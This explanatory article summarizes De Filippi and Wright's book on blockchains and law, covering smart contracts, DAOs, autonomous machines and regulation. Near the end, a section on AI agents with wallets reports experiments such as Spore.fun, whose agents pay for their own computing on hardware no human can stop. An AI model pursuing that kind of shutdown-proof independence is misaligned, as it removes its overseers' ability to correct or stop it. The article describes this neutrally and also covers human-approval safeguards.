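# "Blockchain and the Law: The Rule of Code", a book by De Filippi and Wright

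## What the book is and the technology it describes

*Blockchain and the Law: The Rule of Code* is a book about blockchains by Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright. Harvard University Press published it in April 2018. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep. No single party can easily alter it, because the computers must agree on each addition. Bitcoin, the digital currency that started in 2009, runs on one. People can also use a blockchain to set up rules in software that take effect without a court, company or official to apply them. De Filippi and Wright examine how this affects law.

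When the book appeared, De Filippi was a permanent researcher at the French national research organization CNRS and Université Paris II, and a faculty associate at Harvard Law School's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Wright was an associate clinical professor at Yeshiva University's Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law and directed its Blockchain Project.

The book has twelve chapters in five parts. Part one (chapters 1 and 2) is about the technology. Part two (3 to 5) covers digital currencies, contracts, and securities and derivatives. Part three (6 and 7) covers public records and hard-to-censor systems for file-sharing and communication. Part four (8 to 10) covers organizations that people run through code, organizations with no human managers, and machines that trade with one another. Part five (11 and 12) is about how governments might regulate these systems and whether they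 might write some of their own laws as code.

### How a permissionless blockchain works

De Filippi and Wright concentrate on permissionless blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, which anyone may use or help to run (p. 32). Companies and governments also use permissioned ledgers, where a consortium decides who can join. Mimi Zou mentions in *Code*, a review of the book, that some advocates of permissionless blockchains refuse to call permissioned ledgers blockchains. For De Filippi and Wright's purposes, the difference is that a regulator can find the consortium behind a permissioned ledger.

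Suppose Alice wants to send Bob one bitcoin. She needs an account, which consists of a public address, similar to an account number, and a private key, which works as a password (p. 2). Her own software generates both, so she doesn't need a bank to issue them. She writes a message that moves one bitcoin from her address to Bob's and signs it with the private key. Only someone with that key could have produced the signature, and anyone can check it against the matching public key. Her software then sends the message to some of the computers in the network, called nodes, which check the signature, confirm that she has the bitcoin to spend, and pass the message on.

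The transaction then waits for miners, the operators who add transactions to the record. They gather waiting transactions into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing power to solve and almost none to check. The winner adds the block and collects new bitcoin plus fees. (Ethereum worked in much the same way until 2022, when it replaced miners with validators, who put up a deposit that they can lose by cheating.) Each block also contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the previous block that changes if anything in that block changes. So a person who wanted to erase Alice's payment would have to redo the work on the block containing it and on every block since, faster than everyone else adds new ones. De Filippi and Wright describe altering the record as "difficult and costly" for any one party (p. 2), rather than impossible.

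Bitcoin's blockchain is mostly a record of who holds what. Ethereum, which went live in July 2015, also stores programs. A smart contract is such a program, and it carries out its terms automatically when its conditions are met. For example, a farmer and an insurer might agree on a payout if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. The insurer deposits the money with the program at the start. At the end of the month, the program sends the money to the farmer if rainfall was below 20 millimetres and returns it to the insurer otherwise. Neither of them can halt the payment unless they wrote the code to allow it. Because nodes all over the world run the same program, switching off one computer doesn't stop it.

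The term "smart contract" is a little misleading. De Filippi, Wray and Sileno (2021), in *Smart contracts*, define it as "code deployed in a blockchain environment", or the source code behind it. This definition does not require two parties or an agreement, so a smart contract may or may not also be a contract in the legal sense.

The farmer's program can use only data on the blockchain, and rainfall data is not on the blockchain. The program therefore needs an oracle, a person or data source that supplies outside facts to a smart contract. Here, a weather service could be the oracle. In the book, oracles also allow the parties' obligations to change as circumstances change (p. 75), a point that Quintais, Bodó and colleagues (2019) pick out in *Blockchain and the Law*, a review article that shares the book's title. But relying on an oracle means that the parties must again trust somebody.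 If the weather service posts the wrong figure, the program will pay the wrong person.

### The seven characteristics

In chapter 2 (pp. 33–45) De Filippi and Wright attribute seven characteristics to blockchains:

1. Blockchains are disintermediated and transnational. They work across borders without a central operator.
2. They are resilient and tamper-resistant. Many computers hold copies, and one valid copy anywhere is enough to restore the rest (p. 2).
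3. They are transparent, since anyone can see the transactions, and the data on them are nonrepudiable: a person who has signed with a private key cannot plausibly deny it later.
4. They are pseudonymous. Users deal with each other through addresses and need not give their names.
5. They have incentives and cost structures, such as the block rewards and fees that pay people to maintain the network.
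6. They have consensus mechanisms, through which strangers can agree on the current state of the record.
7. They allow autonomy: software can run on them independently of any one party.

The seventh matters most to the argument, and the history in the book's first chapter shows why. Napster, the music-sharing service, linked millions of home computers at its peak, but it kept a central index of the songs on them. Courts found Napster liable for copyright infringement in part because it maintained that index. Napster scrubbed the index, and its users gradually left. Gnutella and BitTorrent, which came next, had no central index. A search on Gnutella passed from computer to computer until it reached one that had the file.

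People used those networks to share files. With smart contracts, they can run a whole service across a network in the same way, and the service can hold money. De Filippi and Wright mention exchanges (p. 4) and casinos (p. 5). An ordinary online casino depends on a company, which depends on a hosting provider and a payment processor. All of them have addresses, and a regulator can put pressure on any of them (p. 6). A casino that consists only of smart contracts has no such operator, and the network will execute its code whether or not the code complies with the law (p. 6). The first six characteristics alone would describe a very robust database, and the seventh makes it a system of rules that no particular party can suspend.

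Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, though, and it depends on the other six. Code is independent of any one party only while many separate people run the network. Five months after publication, in BREAKER's interview *The Authors of “Blockchain and the Law” Want You to Rethink the Internet* (2018), Wright said that mining on Bitcoin and Ethereum had consolidated so far that the miners "effectively become an identifiable intermediary". De Filippi and Wright also classify blockchain protocols as application protocols that run on top of the internet's transport layer (p. 48), so a user still needs an internet provider.

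Lawful and unlawful users benefit from the same features. A record that no official can quietly rewrite is as attractive for land titles as it is for publishing material that a court has ordered off the internet. De Filippi and Wright call this the "dual nature" of blockchains (p. 46) and organize much of the book around it.

### Code as a kind of architecture

The idea that software can do what rules do was about twenty years old by then. Its best-known proponent is the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Zou observes that his framework is plainly visible in the book.

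Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, was answering Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference that cyberspace deserved its own body of law about as much as horses did. Lessig replied that cyberspace can teach us something general about regulation, because it shows how much of regulation is not law. He describes four kinds of constraint on what people do. Law constrains through the threat of punishment, for example for driving faster than 55 miles an hour. Social norms constrain through other people's disapproval, which you would face for buying a friend but not for buying a newspaper. Markets constrain through price. The fourth constraint is architecture, the physical world as people find it or have made it. A solid wall stops people from snooping, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart whether or not anyone intended that.

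Lessig argued that the architecture of cyberspace is its code, by which he meant the software and hardware that make it what it is. The people who write the code choose whether a site demands a password or admits people anonymously, whether a system leaves a trail back to the user, and whether it permits encryption. These choices make some conduct possible and other conduct impossible. Lessig showed why this matters to lawyers with the example of selling pornography to children. A child has trouble passing for an adult in a shop, so the clerk knows when to refuse. A website in the 1990s received identical requests from adults and children. The same statute could therefore work in the shop and fail online purely because the two were designed differently.

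Architecture also differs from law in its timing. The blog post *Blockchains and the Emergence of a Lex Cryptographia* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) distinguishes constraints that steer people in advance from those that punish them afterwards. A driver can break the speed limit and accept the fine, but someone without the password has no equivalent option.

Lessig thought governments could regulate behaviour online by pushing for changes to the code, since people write it and can rewrite it. In an essay for *Harvard Magazine*, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he warned that if the public took no part in these design choices, coders would make them alone.

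De Filippi and Wright accept the account of code but see a difficulty with the remedy, since pushing for a different design requires someone who can be pressured to change it. De Filippi told BREAKER that a government can normally influence a platform's code by pressing the company that operates the platform. When no such company exists, she said, the code binds its users more tightly because outsiders can no longer change it, "at least not easily".

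### From merchants' law to lex cryptographica

Wright and De Filippi (2015) set out the book's central idea three years before it was published, in *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia*, an article dated 10 March 2015. They predicted that wide use of blockchains would expand "a new subset of law", which they named lex cryptographia and defined as "rules administered through self-executing smart contracts and decentralized (autonomous) organizations". A decentralized organization is a group whose members govern it mainly through smart contracts, usually by voting with tokens; the word "autonomous" extends the definition to organizations run by code rather than by their members. Ethereum was still four months from launch when they made this prediction.

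Wright and De Filippi's Latin name places their new law third in a line, after lex mercatoria and lex informatica. Philosophical Disquisitions retells this history clearly. Medieval Europe was divided into many small states, and merchants traded across borders where each ruler's law ended, so they developed their own customary rules, the lex mercatoria. Local legal systems gradually recognized these rules, often because rulers gained tax benefits.

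Lex informatica is the equivalent for computer networks. In the blog's account, it consists of the norms that early internet users made for themselves, largely through private contracts such as software licences. Reidenberg (1997), who coined the term's modern use in *Lex Informatica*, used it more technically to mean the rules for information flows that a system's design imposes on participants, down to the default settings. Unlike a licence agreement, a default setting doesn't need a court to enforce it. Lex cryptographica is much closer to Reidenberg's version. Grimmelmann (2005) calls Reidenberg's article the most important intellectual precursor of Lessig's formulation.

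The comparison with the merchants is looser. Their rules grew out of practice, and merchants judged disputes, so a trader whose ship had sunk could explain that to them. A smart contract's programmers have to settle such questions when they write it. Because relatively few people can write smart contracts, some of the sceptics described in Philosophical Disquisitions expected programmers to become a new set of trusted third parties.

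The merchants' law is a helpful precedent because states eventually absorbed much of it, and they gained some control over the internet as well. De Filippi and Wright recall two people who had expected otherwise. Timothy May, an early member of the "cypherpunk" movement of cryptography enthusiasts, predicted in 1988 that encryption would free individuals from the state (p. 1), and John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent in 1996 (p. 7). They reject May's "crypto anarchy" outright and expect blockchains to "follow a similar path" to the internet's (p. 8).

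By 2018, De Filippi and Wright had changed the spelling to lex cryptographica. They had earlier described it as a subset of law, but now call it "order without law", a set of "private regulatory frameworks" that people build from smart contracts and that the blockchain's protocol enforces (p. 5). The later wording is bolder because it puts the new rules outside law and potentially in competition with it. The book's thesis is that blockchains let people create and enforce rules through software that no state, company or other single party controls. De Filippi and Wright argue that power could shift from law to such rules as the technology spreads, but that governments can still preserve the rule of law if they find new ways to regulate.

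## The authors' case: contracts, organizations and machines run by code

### Rules with no company behind them

*Blockchain and the Law* starts its argument with how states got control of the internet. In the introduction, De Filippi and Wright describe how governments focused on internet service providers and large online companies, and increasingly left it to those companies to police everyone else (p. 7). Governments rarely had to pursue users individually, because an order to a single search engine changes what millions of people can find. China, Russia, North Korea and Iran went further and built national firewalls (pp. 7–8).

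A casino made only of smart contracts has no company to receive such an order. If it has a million users, a regulator must go after a million people, many of them abroad, whom it knows only by their blockchain addresses. They all still live under some country's law, but enforcing that law has become far more expensive. De Filippi and Wright compare this to file sharing, writing that blockchains could "do to securities law what the Internet did to copyright law" (p. 103). Copyright law remained in force, but for years a great many people ignored it without consequence.

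Evasion alone wouldn't shift much power, since most people have no wish to gamble illegally. Law-abiding users would also have to switch to blockchains, and De Filippi and Wright think they might, because code can make dealings cheaper and let strangers do business without trusting each other. If payments, share trading and company votes all moved onto blockchains, the people who write the protocols would set rules that legislatures and agencies set now. De Filippi and Wright predict this "structural shift of power" if the technology matures (p. 7).

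De Filippi and Wright warn that "algocratic systems", in which fixed rules in software replace officials, might restrain people's freedom. The warning appears in an extract from the book in Harvard University Press Blog's *The Rule of Code vs. The Rule of Law*, where they also quote Lessig: "When governments are gone, other interests will take their place." De Filippi told BREAKER that the same technology could produce crypto-anarchy or "a totalitarian form of self-executing rules", depending on who designs it.

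### An earthquake policy in code

Insurance is a good example of what enforcement by code offers. Say Dana owns a house in a city where an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more strikes about once a century. She pays $400 for a year's cover. The insurer deposits $20,000 in a smart contract, using a digital currency that tracks the dollar. If the oracle reports a quake of at least 6.5 within 50 kilometres of the city, the program sends Dana the $20,000. Otherwise it returns the money to the insurer after twelve months.

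In March a magnitude 6.7 earthquake strikes, the oracle posts the figure, and Dana receives $20,000 within minutes. No adjuster visits, because the payout depends on the quake's magnitude, not the damage. She keeps the full $20,000 if her house is untouched, and gets no more than that if repairs cost $60,000, which would leave her $40,000 short. If the quake had measured 6.4, she would have received nothing, even if it had brought down her chimney.

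Under an ordinary policy on the same terms, the insurer holds the money, and if it refuses to pay, Dana has to sue. If her lawyer costs $8,000 and she has a 60 percent chance of winning, her claim is worth 0.6 × $20,000 − $8,000 = $4,000, so she would be sensible to accept an offer of $5,000. The smart contract avoids this haggling because the insurer hands over the money before anyone knows whether there will be a quake.

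The oracle can be wrong. Suppose the true magnitude was 6.7 but the oracle posts an early estimate of 6.3. The program does nothing, and at the end of the year it returns the $20,000 to the insurer. Or somebody types 7.3 for a harmless 5.3, and Dana receives $20,000 that the insurer never owed her. In both cases the code ran exactly as written. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can ensure only that data came from a particular source, not that it is correct. Taking the median of five sources would correct for a typing error in one of them, but it wouldn't help if all five had copied the same agency's early estimate.

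A court can repair such mistakes afterwards by looking at the corrected reading and ordering the insurer to pay or Dana to return the money. The smart contract leaves that power in place but changes who has to sue. After the false 7.3 reading, Dana has the money, so the insurer must decide whether $20,000 is worth a lawsuit. If it knows its customer only by a blockchain address, it may not be able to find out whom to sue.

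Paying in advance also ties up money. Dana's expected payout is 1 percent of $20,000, or $200, so the other half of her premium has to compensate the insurer for locking up $20,000 for a year. An ordinary insurer with 1,000 such policies in unconnected regions would expect about ten payouts a year, or $200,000 in all. It would keep several times that in reserve, but far less than the $20 million that 1,000 fully funded smart contracts require. Customers will probably bear the cost of locking up the extra money.

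### Smart contracts as legal contracts

Dana's policy is a program, but De Filippi and Wright argue that a US court would usually enforce it as a contract, because the main test is whether the parties had an "intent to be contractually bound" (pp. 79–80). If Dana and the insurer both meant to commit themselves, it matters little that they did so in code.

De Filippi and Wright consider hybrid agreements, in which a smart contract records only some of the promises in a larger deal, more realistic than agreements written entirely in code (p. 77). The rule "pay $20,000 at magnitude 6.5" is easy to code, but a promise to act in good faith or use best efforts is not, nor is Dana's assurance that she described her house truthfully. Lawyers would therefore write the open-ended parts in prose and have the document refer to the program for the parts that work like a formula (pp. 77–78).

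In Quintais and colleagues' summary of the argument, the distinctive gain is that the parties spend less on monitoring each other and have fewer chances to behave opportunistically (p. 80). Dana doesn't need to worry that her insurer is insolvent or will stall, because it has already put up the money. Code is also precise and easy to reuse. De Filippi and Wright imagine libraries of tested clauses that people could pick from and machines could use with each other.

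They also describe five limits that the technology had not overcome (pp. 83–88). One is privacy, since a public blockchain is poorly suited to terms that a company wants to hide from its competitors. Another is the difficulty of putting open-ended obligations into code, especially in long relationships where the parties keep adjusting what they expect of each other. A third is pseudonymity, because correcting an error requires finding the person who benefited from it, as in the insurer example above.

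The fourth limit is that, if everyone uses the same few templates, people may get into the habit of trusting them because they are automatic, and agree to faulty terms they could have changed on paper. This is in tension with the hope for clause libraries, since a library can spread bugs as easily as good drafting.

De Filippi and Wright suspect that the last limit, crime, may be the most serious. Wright explained to BREAKER that criminals struggle to cooperate partly because they cannot take each other to court. A smart contract gives them a way to guarantee payment without a court. The book's extreme case is a contract for an assassination. Like the earthquake policy, it would pay without anyone's permission, which is an advantage in insurance but a problem here.

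### Organizations with fewer people in charge

Chapters 8 to 10 describe systems in which people have progressively less control. Chapter 8 begins with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that firms exist because organizing work inside one can be cheaper than negotiating a separate contract for each task. Running a firm also costs money, and code could cut some of that cost. An ordinary company might use smart contracts to count shareholders' votes and distribute payments, which would reduce the risk of fraud and miscalculation.

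Decentralized organizations go further and use smart contracts "as their primary or exclusive source of governance" (p. 136). For example, 500 people could pool $1 million under a rule that the holders of a majority of tokens must approve any payment. No treasurer has the key to the fund, so none can steal the money. Members who have never met can therefore share a fund, and De Filippi and Wright hope such groups will be transparent, inclusive and run for their participants (p. 139). Their examples include The DAO, an investment fund launched on Ethereum in 2016.

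However, members of these groups typically vote in proportion to the tokens they hold (p. 137). If one member buys 51 percent of the tokens, the other 499 have no say in where the million goes. De Filippi and Wright worry more that outsiders could exploit flaws in the code (p. 141), and that members could be personally liable for the group's debts when it isn't set up as a company.

A DAO, as the book uses the term, also does away with members' votes. Fixed code or an AI system makes the decisions, and the organization becomes "increasingly untethered from human control" (p. 147). The idea draws partly on the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's thought experiment about a company that owns itself. De Filippi and Wright find such organizations attractive because set rules give people and machines certainty when they deal with strangers (p. 151), and because having no managers removes the risk that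 managers will enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense (p. 152).

The book also warns that if DAOs operate more cheaply than human-run firms, they could drive those firms out and become monopolies, leaving a society in which "people are collectively worse off" (p. 153). Such monopolies would have no executives for regulators to summon or the press to criticize. It is unclear how likely this outcome is. A few months after publication, De Filippi told BREAKER that it was hard to imagine an organization with no need for human influence on its decisions, and that most would use some automation while people continued to make decisions.

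### Machines that hold money

Chapter 10 is about physical machines controlled by code. De Filippi and Wright discussed much of the same material in a Slate article that Low (2018) reposted in *Blockchain May Make Internet of Things Devices More Productive*. The article opens with a small drone that took off over a snowy Russian field on 6 March 2016 and followed a path set by a smart contract on Ethereum, without anyone holding a remote control. According to De Filippi and Wright, stopping the flight would have meant physically disabling the drone or modifying the blockchain.

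Most of their examples are more ordinary. IBM and Samsung worked on a washing machine that orders and pays for its own detergent. A garden sprinkler could pay the air conditioner a tiny sum for a temperature reading instead of needing its own underground sensor. De Filippi and Wright argue that US law can already handle such purchases. Two statutes on electronic transactions, the E-Sign Act and UETA, treat a device as a passive conduit for the person behind it, much like a fax machine.

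That works only while a person is behind it. De Filippi and Wright imagine a robot that cares for elderly people, charges them in digital currency, and spends its earnings on electricity, repairs and upgrades. As long as it earned enough and its blockchain kept running, it could keep operating without its manufacturer.

A modest version of this exists as art. The plantoid, which a group of artists began in 2015, is a metal flower with a smart contract attached. Joho the Blog's *An autonomous flower that merges AI and Blockchain* has live notes from a talk in which De Filippi explained how it reproduces. Passers-by send it cryptocurrency, and it nods its flower in thanks. When it has collected enough, the smart contract opens a call for proposals for the next plantoid. Donors vote with small payments, and the contract hires the winning artist to build it. Part of the money raised by each new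 flower goes to the artist whose design it came from, so artists gain when others copy their work.

The plantoid shows software holding a budget and commissioning work, although people choose the design, weld the metal and supply all the money. When asked whether she owned it, De Filippi said that she owned the physical object but not the code or the smart contract, and that she would probably be liable if the sculpture fell on someone.

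Her talk also distinguished decisional from operational autonomy, a distinction the book's argument needs. Decisional autonomy is the ability to choose, and a self-driving car that picks its route has only this kind. Operational autonomy means that nobody maintains the system or can switch it off, and it may be the only kind the simplest smart contract has. De Filippi and Wright worry about machines with both. They warn that anyone could build such a machine, including an automated weapon, and that no human could stop it unless its smart contract provided a way to do so (p. 169).

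This warning applies more to software than to physical machines. A drone's battery runs down, and a police officer can throw a net over it, but neither can stop a piece of software that hires people or moves money. Building in a stopping function would help, but somebody must then have the power to use it, and a court can give that person orders. A designer therefore has to give up some of the system's independence to make it safer.

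### Who pays for the harm?

Suppose the care robot drops a client, who wins $200,000 in damages, and the robot's account holds $300,000. In the article that Low reposted, De Filippi and Wright point out that the law of agency treats a device as the tool of whoever has the power to control it. Nobody has that power over this robot, so the money might have to come from its creator, its users or the robot's own account.

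The creator may have released the code years earlier and have no way to change it. The accident may also have come from something the robot learned, or from its dealings with other devices, so that nobody can trace the harm to a particular line of code. The users only hired a carer, so making them pay would be a bit like charging a taxi's passengers for a crash, and most of them would be hard to find if they paid from pseudonymous accounts. The robot has the money, but the client can't sue it because it isn't a legal person.

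The book therefore considers giving such machines legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, sue and be sued (p. 168). The legal scholar Lawrence Solum explored the idea in 1991, and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a form of "electronic personhood" in 2017. If the machine were a legal person, the injured client could sue it and would win a judgment for $200,000.

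It might not give her the money. When a company refuses to pay, a court can order its bank to hand over the funds and can punish directors who obstruct it. The robot has no bank or directors, and only its smart contract controls the $300,000. Unless somebody wrote in a function for paying court orders, no one has the authority to take the money. De Filippi suggested in her talk that machines might instead have to carry insurance. That would compensate victims without anyone having to take money from the robot's account, although someone would still have to make an ownerless robot keep paying its premiums.

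Shawn Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that software can already have most of the benefits of legal personhood, without new legislation. A limited liability company can hold title to a house, which a robot cannot. So a founder registers a company whose operating agreement gives legal effect to a program's decisions, and makes an enforceable commitment not to interfere. The software, which need not be intelligent, then "inhabits" the company and can, for practical purposes, sign contracts, own property and go to court. Bayern suggests a charity whose algorithm awards grants long after the donor has died.

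Bayern doesn't think it needs a blockchain either. He thinks much of the enthusiasm for blockchains in this area is a misunderstanding, and notes that people have modified some of them, so the law may have to protect the software's independence where the technology doesn't. His version also eases the liability problem. The client can collect in the ordinary way if the care robot's company keeps its $300,000 in a bank, though she has the same trouble collecting as before if the company puts the money in a smart contract with no override.

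### AI agents with wallets

De Filippi and Wright expected that machines could operate independently of any third party "in a matter of decades" (p. 165). AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, now hold cryptocurrency wallets, and some promoters call them autonomous for that reason.

Allen and colleagues call this a misconception. They separate "intelligence autonomy" from "execution autonomy", which is close to De Filippi's distinction between deciding and operating. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. A wallet lets them pay for things without asking a human each time, but an operator can still shut down the servers they run on.

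Studies of AI agents on blockchains suggest that even the automation is more limited than it looks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4 percent of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registrations on several blockchains and classed 49.5 percent as empty, 47 percent as mass-produced entries that hardly anyone revisited, and 0.9 percent as genuine, active agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that the vast majority of crypto investment agents did not trade autonomously. It also notes that a blockchain shows what an agent did but not who or what prompted it, so a person could be controlling the agent.

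There is at least one reported exception. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes an experiment called Spore.fun in which agents held their own wallets, paid for their own computing and ran on secured hardware where no human could intervene to stop them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains how such a system, essentially the care robot without a body, might last by earning enough to cover its running costs and renting new machines as old ones disappeared.

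*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) proposes wallets that need a human signature, and proof of human approval for unusual payments. It also notes that the companies that issue some stablecoins (digital currencies that track the dollar or another asset) can already freeze particular holdings. An agent that keeps its savings in these stablecoins therefore still depends on a company that a court can find.

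## How the authors would regulate blockchains, and how those methods have fared

In chapter 11, De Filippi and Wright take Lessig's four constraints (law, social norms, markets and architecture) and ask how a government could apply each to a system that no company runs. They spend the most time on law, looking for the people such a system still depends on: those who use it, carry its traffic, exchange its tokens, process its transactions, make its hardware and write its code (pp. 175–184). The casino made only of smart contracts is a good test of regulation aimed at each group.

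### Whom the law can reach

A government could first make it an offence to place a bet. The law would reach only the players police can identify inside the country, which won't be many. Suppose they trace 100 players a year out of a million. Each player then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of punishment, so a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of ten cents. Deterring someone who gets $50 of enjoyment a year from gambling would take a $500,000 fine, which is absurd for a few bets.

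De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, review much the same tools with six more years of evidence. They point out that some projects send voting tokens to existing addresses unasked, so a law that held every token holder liable for a decentralized organization's conduct would apply to people who didn't know they had any. It would also frighten careful members into giving up their votes. The government would then have less influence over the organization, because the remaining voters would be outside its jurisdiction.

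Internet providers and search engines are easier to regulate, since a few orders cover nearly everyone in the country. De Filippi and Wright suggest that governments could make them block illegal blockchain applications or stop listing them (p. 8). Taking down the casino's website would deter most casual players, who have no other way to reach the games. However, as De Filippi and colleagues note, the application keeps running and becomes accessible again as soon as somebody builds another site.

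Blocking the blockchain's own traffic would do more damage, because bets travel over the same network as insurance payouts. A provider can't easily tell them apart, so it might have to block everything. Wright and De Filippi warned in their 2015 article that the harshest measures available to governments would violate basic rights.

Cryptocurrency exchanges, where people swap ordinary money for tokens, are the closest thing here to a bank. Many hold their customers' private keys, so they can freeze an account or refuse to send money to the casino. Many governments already require them to check customers' identities. In *CLM v CLN*, a 2022 case about stolen cryptocurrency, the Singapore High Court had trouble identifying the suspected thieves, so it directed freezing orders at exchanges. Regulating exchanges doesn't reach people who keep their own keys. It also gives governments a reason to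 prefer a few large companies, and De Filippi and colleagues worry that such regulation will push blockchains towards the centralization they were supposed to avoid.

Miners look like even more promising targets for regulation because they decide which transactions enter the record. De Filippi told BREAKER that a government could have the miners in its territory ignore transactions from a particular application or "ban specific smart contracts". But miners can move. Iran licensed more than 1,000 mining operations and later banned Bitcoin mining to protect its cities from blackouts. Such a ban may save electricity, but it leaves the government with no lawful miners to give orders to.

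Hardware makers are few and easy to find. Bitcoin miners use chips that have few other uses, so a state could license the sale of those chips without affecting anyone outside the mining business. But Ethereum's validators use ordinary computers, and restricting those would affect everyone who buys one.

The remaining targets are the developers, who can propose changes to a blockchain's protocol but cannot impose them, because each operator decides whether to install the new software. English judges have disagreed about whether developers in this position owe a duty to owners. Tulip Trading, a company that said thieves had taken its bitcoin, sued Bitcoin's core developers to make them help recover it. In 2022 the High Court held that the developers, a "fluctuating body of individuals", owed the company no such duty. In 2023 the Court of Appeal thought that people who alone can fix the software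 might owe one, and sent the case to trial. Tulip Trading dropped the case in April 2024, so the question is still open. Liability would weigh most heavily on volunteers, who would probably stop writing free software if they faced claims for millions.

### Markets, norms and code

A government can also change the cost of using a blockchain. Users pay fees in the network's own token, so the state could buy or sell large amounts of it to raise or lower the price of a transaction. If a bet costs 0.001 tokens in fees and each token is worth $2,000, the fee is $2, and it rises to $4 if government purchases double the token's price. But Dana's earthquake insurer would also pay double, and everyone who already held the token would see their holdings double in value, perhaps including the casino's founders. Roberts (2018), writing in *Fortune*, highlights the book's related question of whether national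 treasuries might run mining operations themselves.

Social norms are the gentlest tool. De Filippi and Wright use the term here for the habits and procedures by which a blockchain's developers and operators make decisions (p. 187). Governments could try to shape these norms through education and working groups (p. 8). This costs little, but developers and operators don't have to comply.

De Filippi has since emphasized it more. In the 2024 article, she and her colleagues argue that members of a blockchain community choose between rival versions of the software partly by guessing what everyone else will choose. Exchanges, wallet companies and well-known individuals can influence those guesses, and governments can pressure some of them. Ethereum's community agreed in 2016 to undo a theft from The DAO, so a blockchain community will sometimes put fairness above the code. But the thief had taken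 about a third of a $150 million fund, and many of the people deciding wanted the money returned. A government asking for an unpopular change would have a harder time, especially with Bitcoin, whose community values a record that nobody can alter.

Finally, a government can regulate architecture by requiring developers to include a backdoor, certifying programs before release, or publishing code of its own. A backdoor would let an official, or anyone who stole the official's key, close the casino. Nobody can add one later to a program whose authors left no way to change it. The casino's authors are unlikely to apply for certification, though it might catch bugs before they cost anyone money.

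### Too early or too late

De Filippi and Wright call these approaches "incomplete solutions" (quoted in Greg Kaza's review for the Cato Institute). They think regulating "too soon" would give the market guidance but could "stamp out potential benefits", while waiting too long may allow "socially objectionable aspects" to emerge. Zou notes that they end by cautioning against premature regulation of uses that nobody has yet fully explored (p. 209).

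Waiting to regulate is riskier with smart contracts than it was with websites. The owner of an ordinary online casino can quickly change the site to comply with a new law. A casino contract released before the law may have no owner and no way to be changed, and the law would then affect only later casinos. De Filippi and Wright's preference for waiting is hard to reconcile with their account of how durable this code is.

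Quintais and colleagues reject the trade-off between regulation and innovation (p. 189), which they consider a very American view. They argue that innovators also need legal certainty, secure property rights and courts that enforce contracts, all of which regulation can supply. De Filippi and colleagues cite some evidence for this from ethnographic research by Inês Faria, who found cryptocurrency exchanges that sought regulation because it would help them get funding and insurance.

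Quintais and colleagues also report evidence against their own objection. New York, Switzerland, Gibraltar and Malta had already issued rules or guidance by the time they wrote, yet cryptocurrency finance still lacked the depth of ordinary finance, though a year or two is a short time to judge by. Their objection is probably right about exchanges, whose customers want to know that their money is safe. It is weaker for the casino, which attracts players partly by ignoring the rules.

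Australia, Thailand and Uganda have tried a compromise by setting up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can experiment while the state suspends particular requirements. De Filippi and colleagues like the idea because companies might use the time to show that a blockchain can do a regulator's job more cheaply. For example, a company may not need to file separate reports of transactions that are already on a public record.

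### Writing the law as code

Chapter 12 takes that idea further. A government could write some of its own laws as smart contracts, which would apply them automatically and treat everyone alike (pp. 196–199). For example, an employer could pay $1,000 in wages through a program that sends $200 to the tax office as income tax and $800 to the worker. Nobody would have to file a form or chase a late payment, and no official could favour a friend. Anyone could check in advance how the program would divide a given wage.

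Now suppose the taxpayer is a self-employed baker, who under US law can deduct "ordinary and necessary" business expenses. Flour qualifies. A week in Paris to study croissants might, depending on how much of it the baker spent in bakeries. Like a promise of good faith, "ordinary and necessary" can't be coded, so a programmer has to substitute something a computer can check, such as a list of approved suppliers or a cap of 30 percent of income. Either will exclude some honest claims. De Filippi and Samer Hassan had already argued, in an article whose abstract P2P Foundation (2017) reproduces, that it is hard to express the ambiguity and flexibility of legal rules in a language a machine can interpret. The vagueness is often deliberate, because it lets courts deal with cases that no legislator foresaw.

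Precise rules are also easier to game. If the program taxes only payments above $10,000, a customer who owes the baker $30,000 can send four payments of $7,500. An inspector would treat them as one payment, but the program would tax none of them unless its author had anticipated the trick. Once one taxpayer has found it, the rest can copy it.

Automatic enforcement also removes useful kinds of leniency. Officials can no longer let a trivial case go, and a company can't break a contract and pay damages when that would be cheaper for everyone involved. De Filippi and Wright also discuss rules that a program tailors to each person. These might fit people's circumstances better, but two people who did the same thing could face different laws.

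By Kaza's account, De Filippi and Wright ultimately favour code as the best tool for regulating other code, even though they fear "the tyranny of code". He asks whether regulators know enough to write such code. A tax office could solve that problem by hiring programmers. It is harder to decide what happens when the baker's rule gives the wrong result. Somebody must have the power to change the program, and taxpayers will have to trust that person much as they trust an official now.

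Quintais and colleagues point out that De Filippi and Wright call "efficiency" the main advantage of such systems (p. 198) but don't define it. If the tax program costs less because the baker can't dispute its decisions, the state saves money at the baker's expense. Quintais and colleagues add that research on automated decisions in welfare and policing has repeatedly found hidden biases, which they think calls for more human oversight.

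### Do the tools undercut the argument?

After ten chapters on systems that are hard to stop, De Filippi and Wright list many ways to do so. Quintais and colleagues find the list "detailed and convincing", and therefore think it undermines the earlier chapters, which they read as arguing that blockchain technology is "difficult, if not impossible to regulate".

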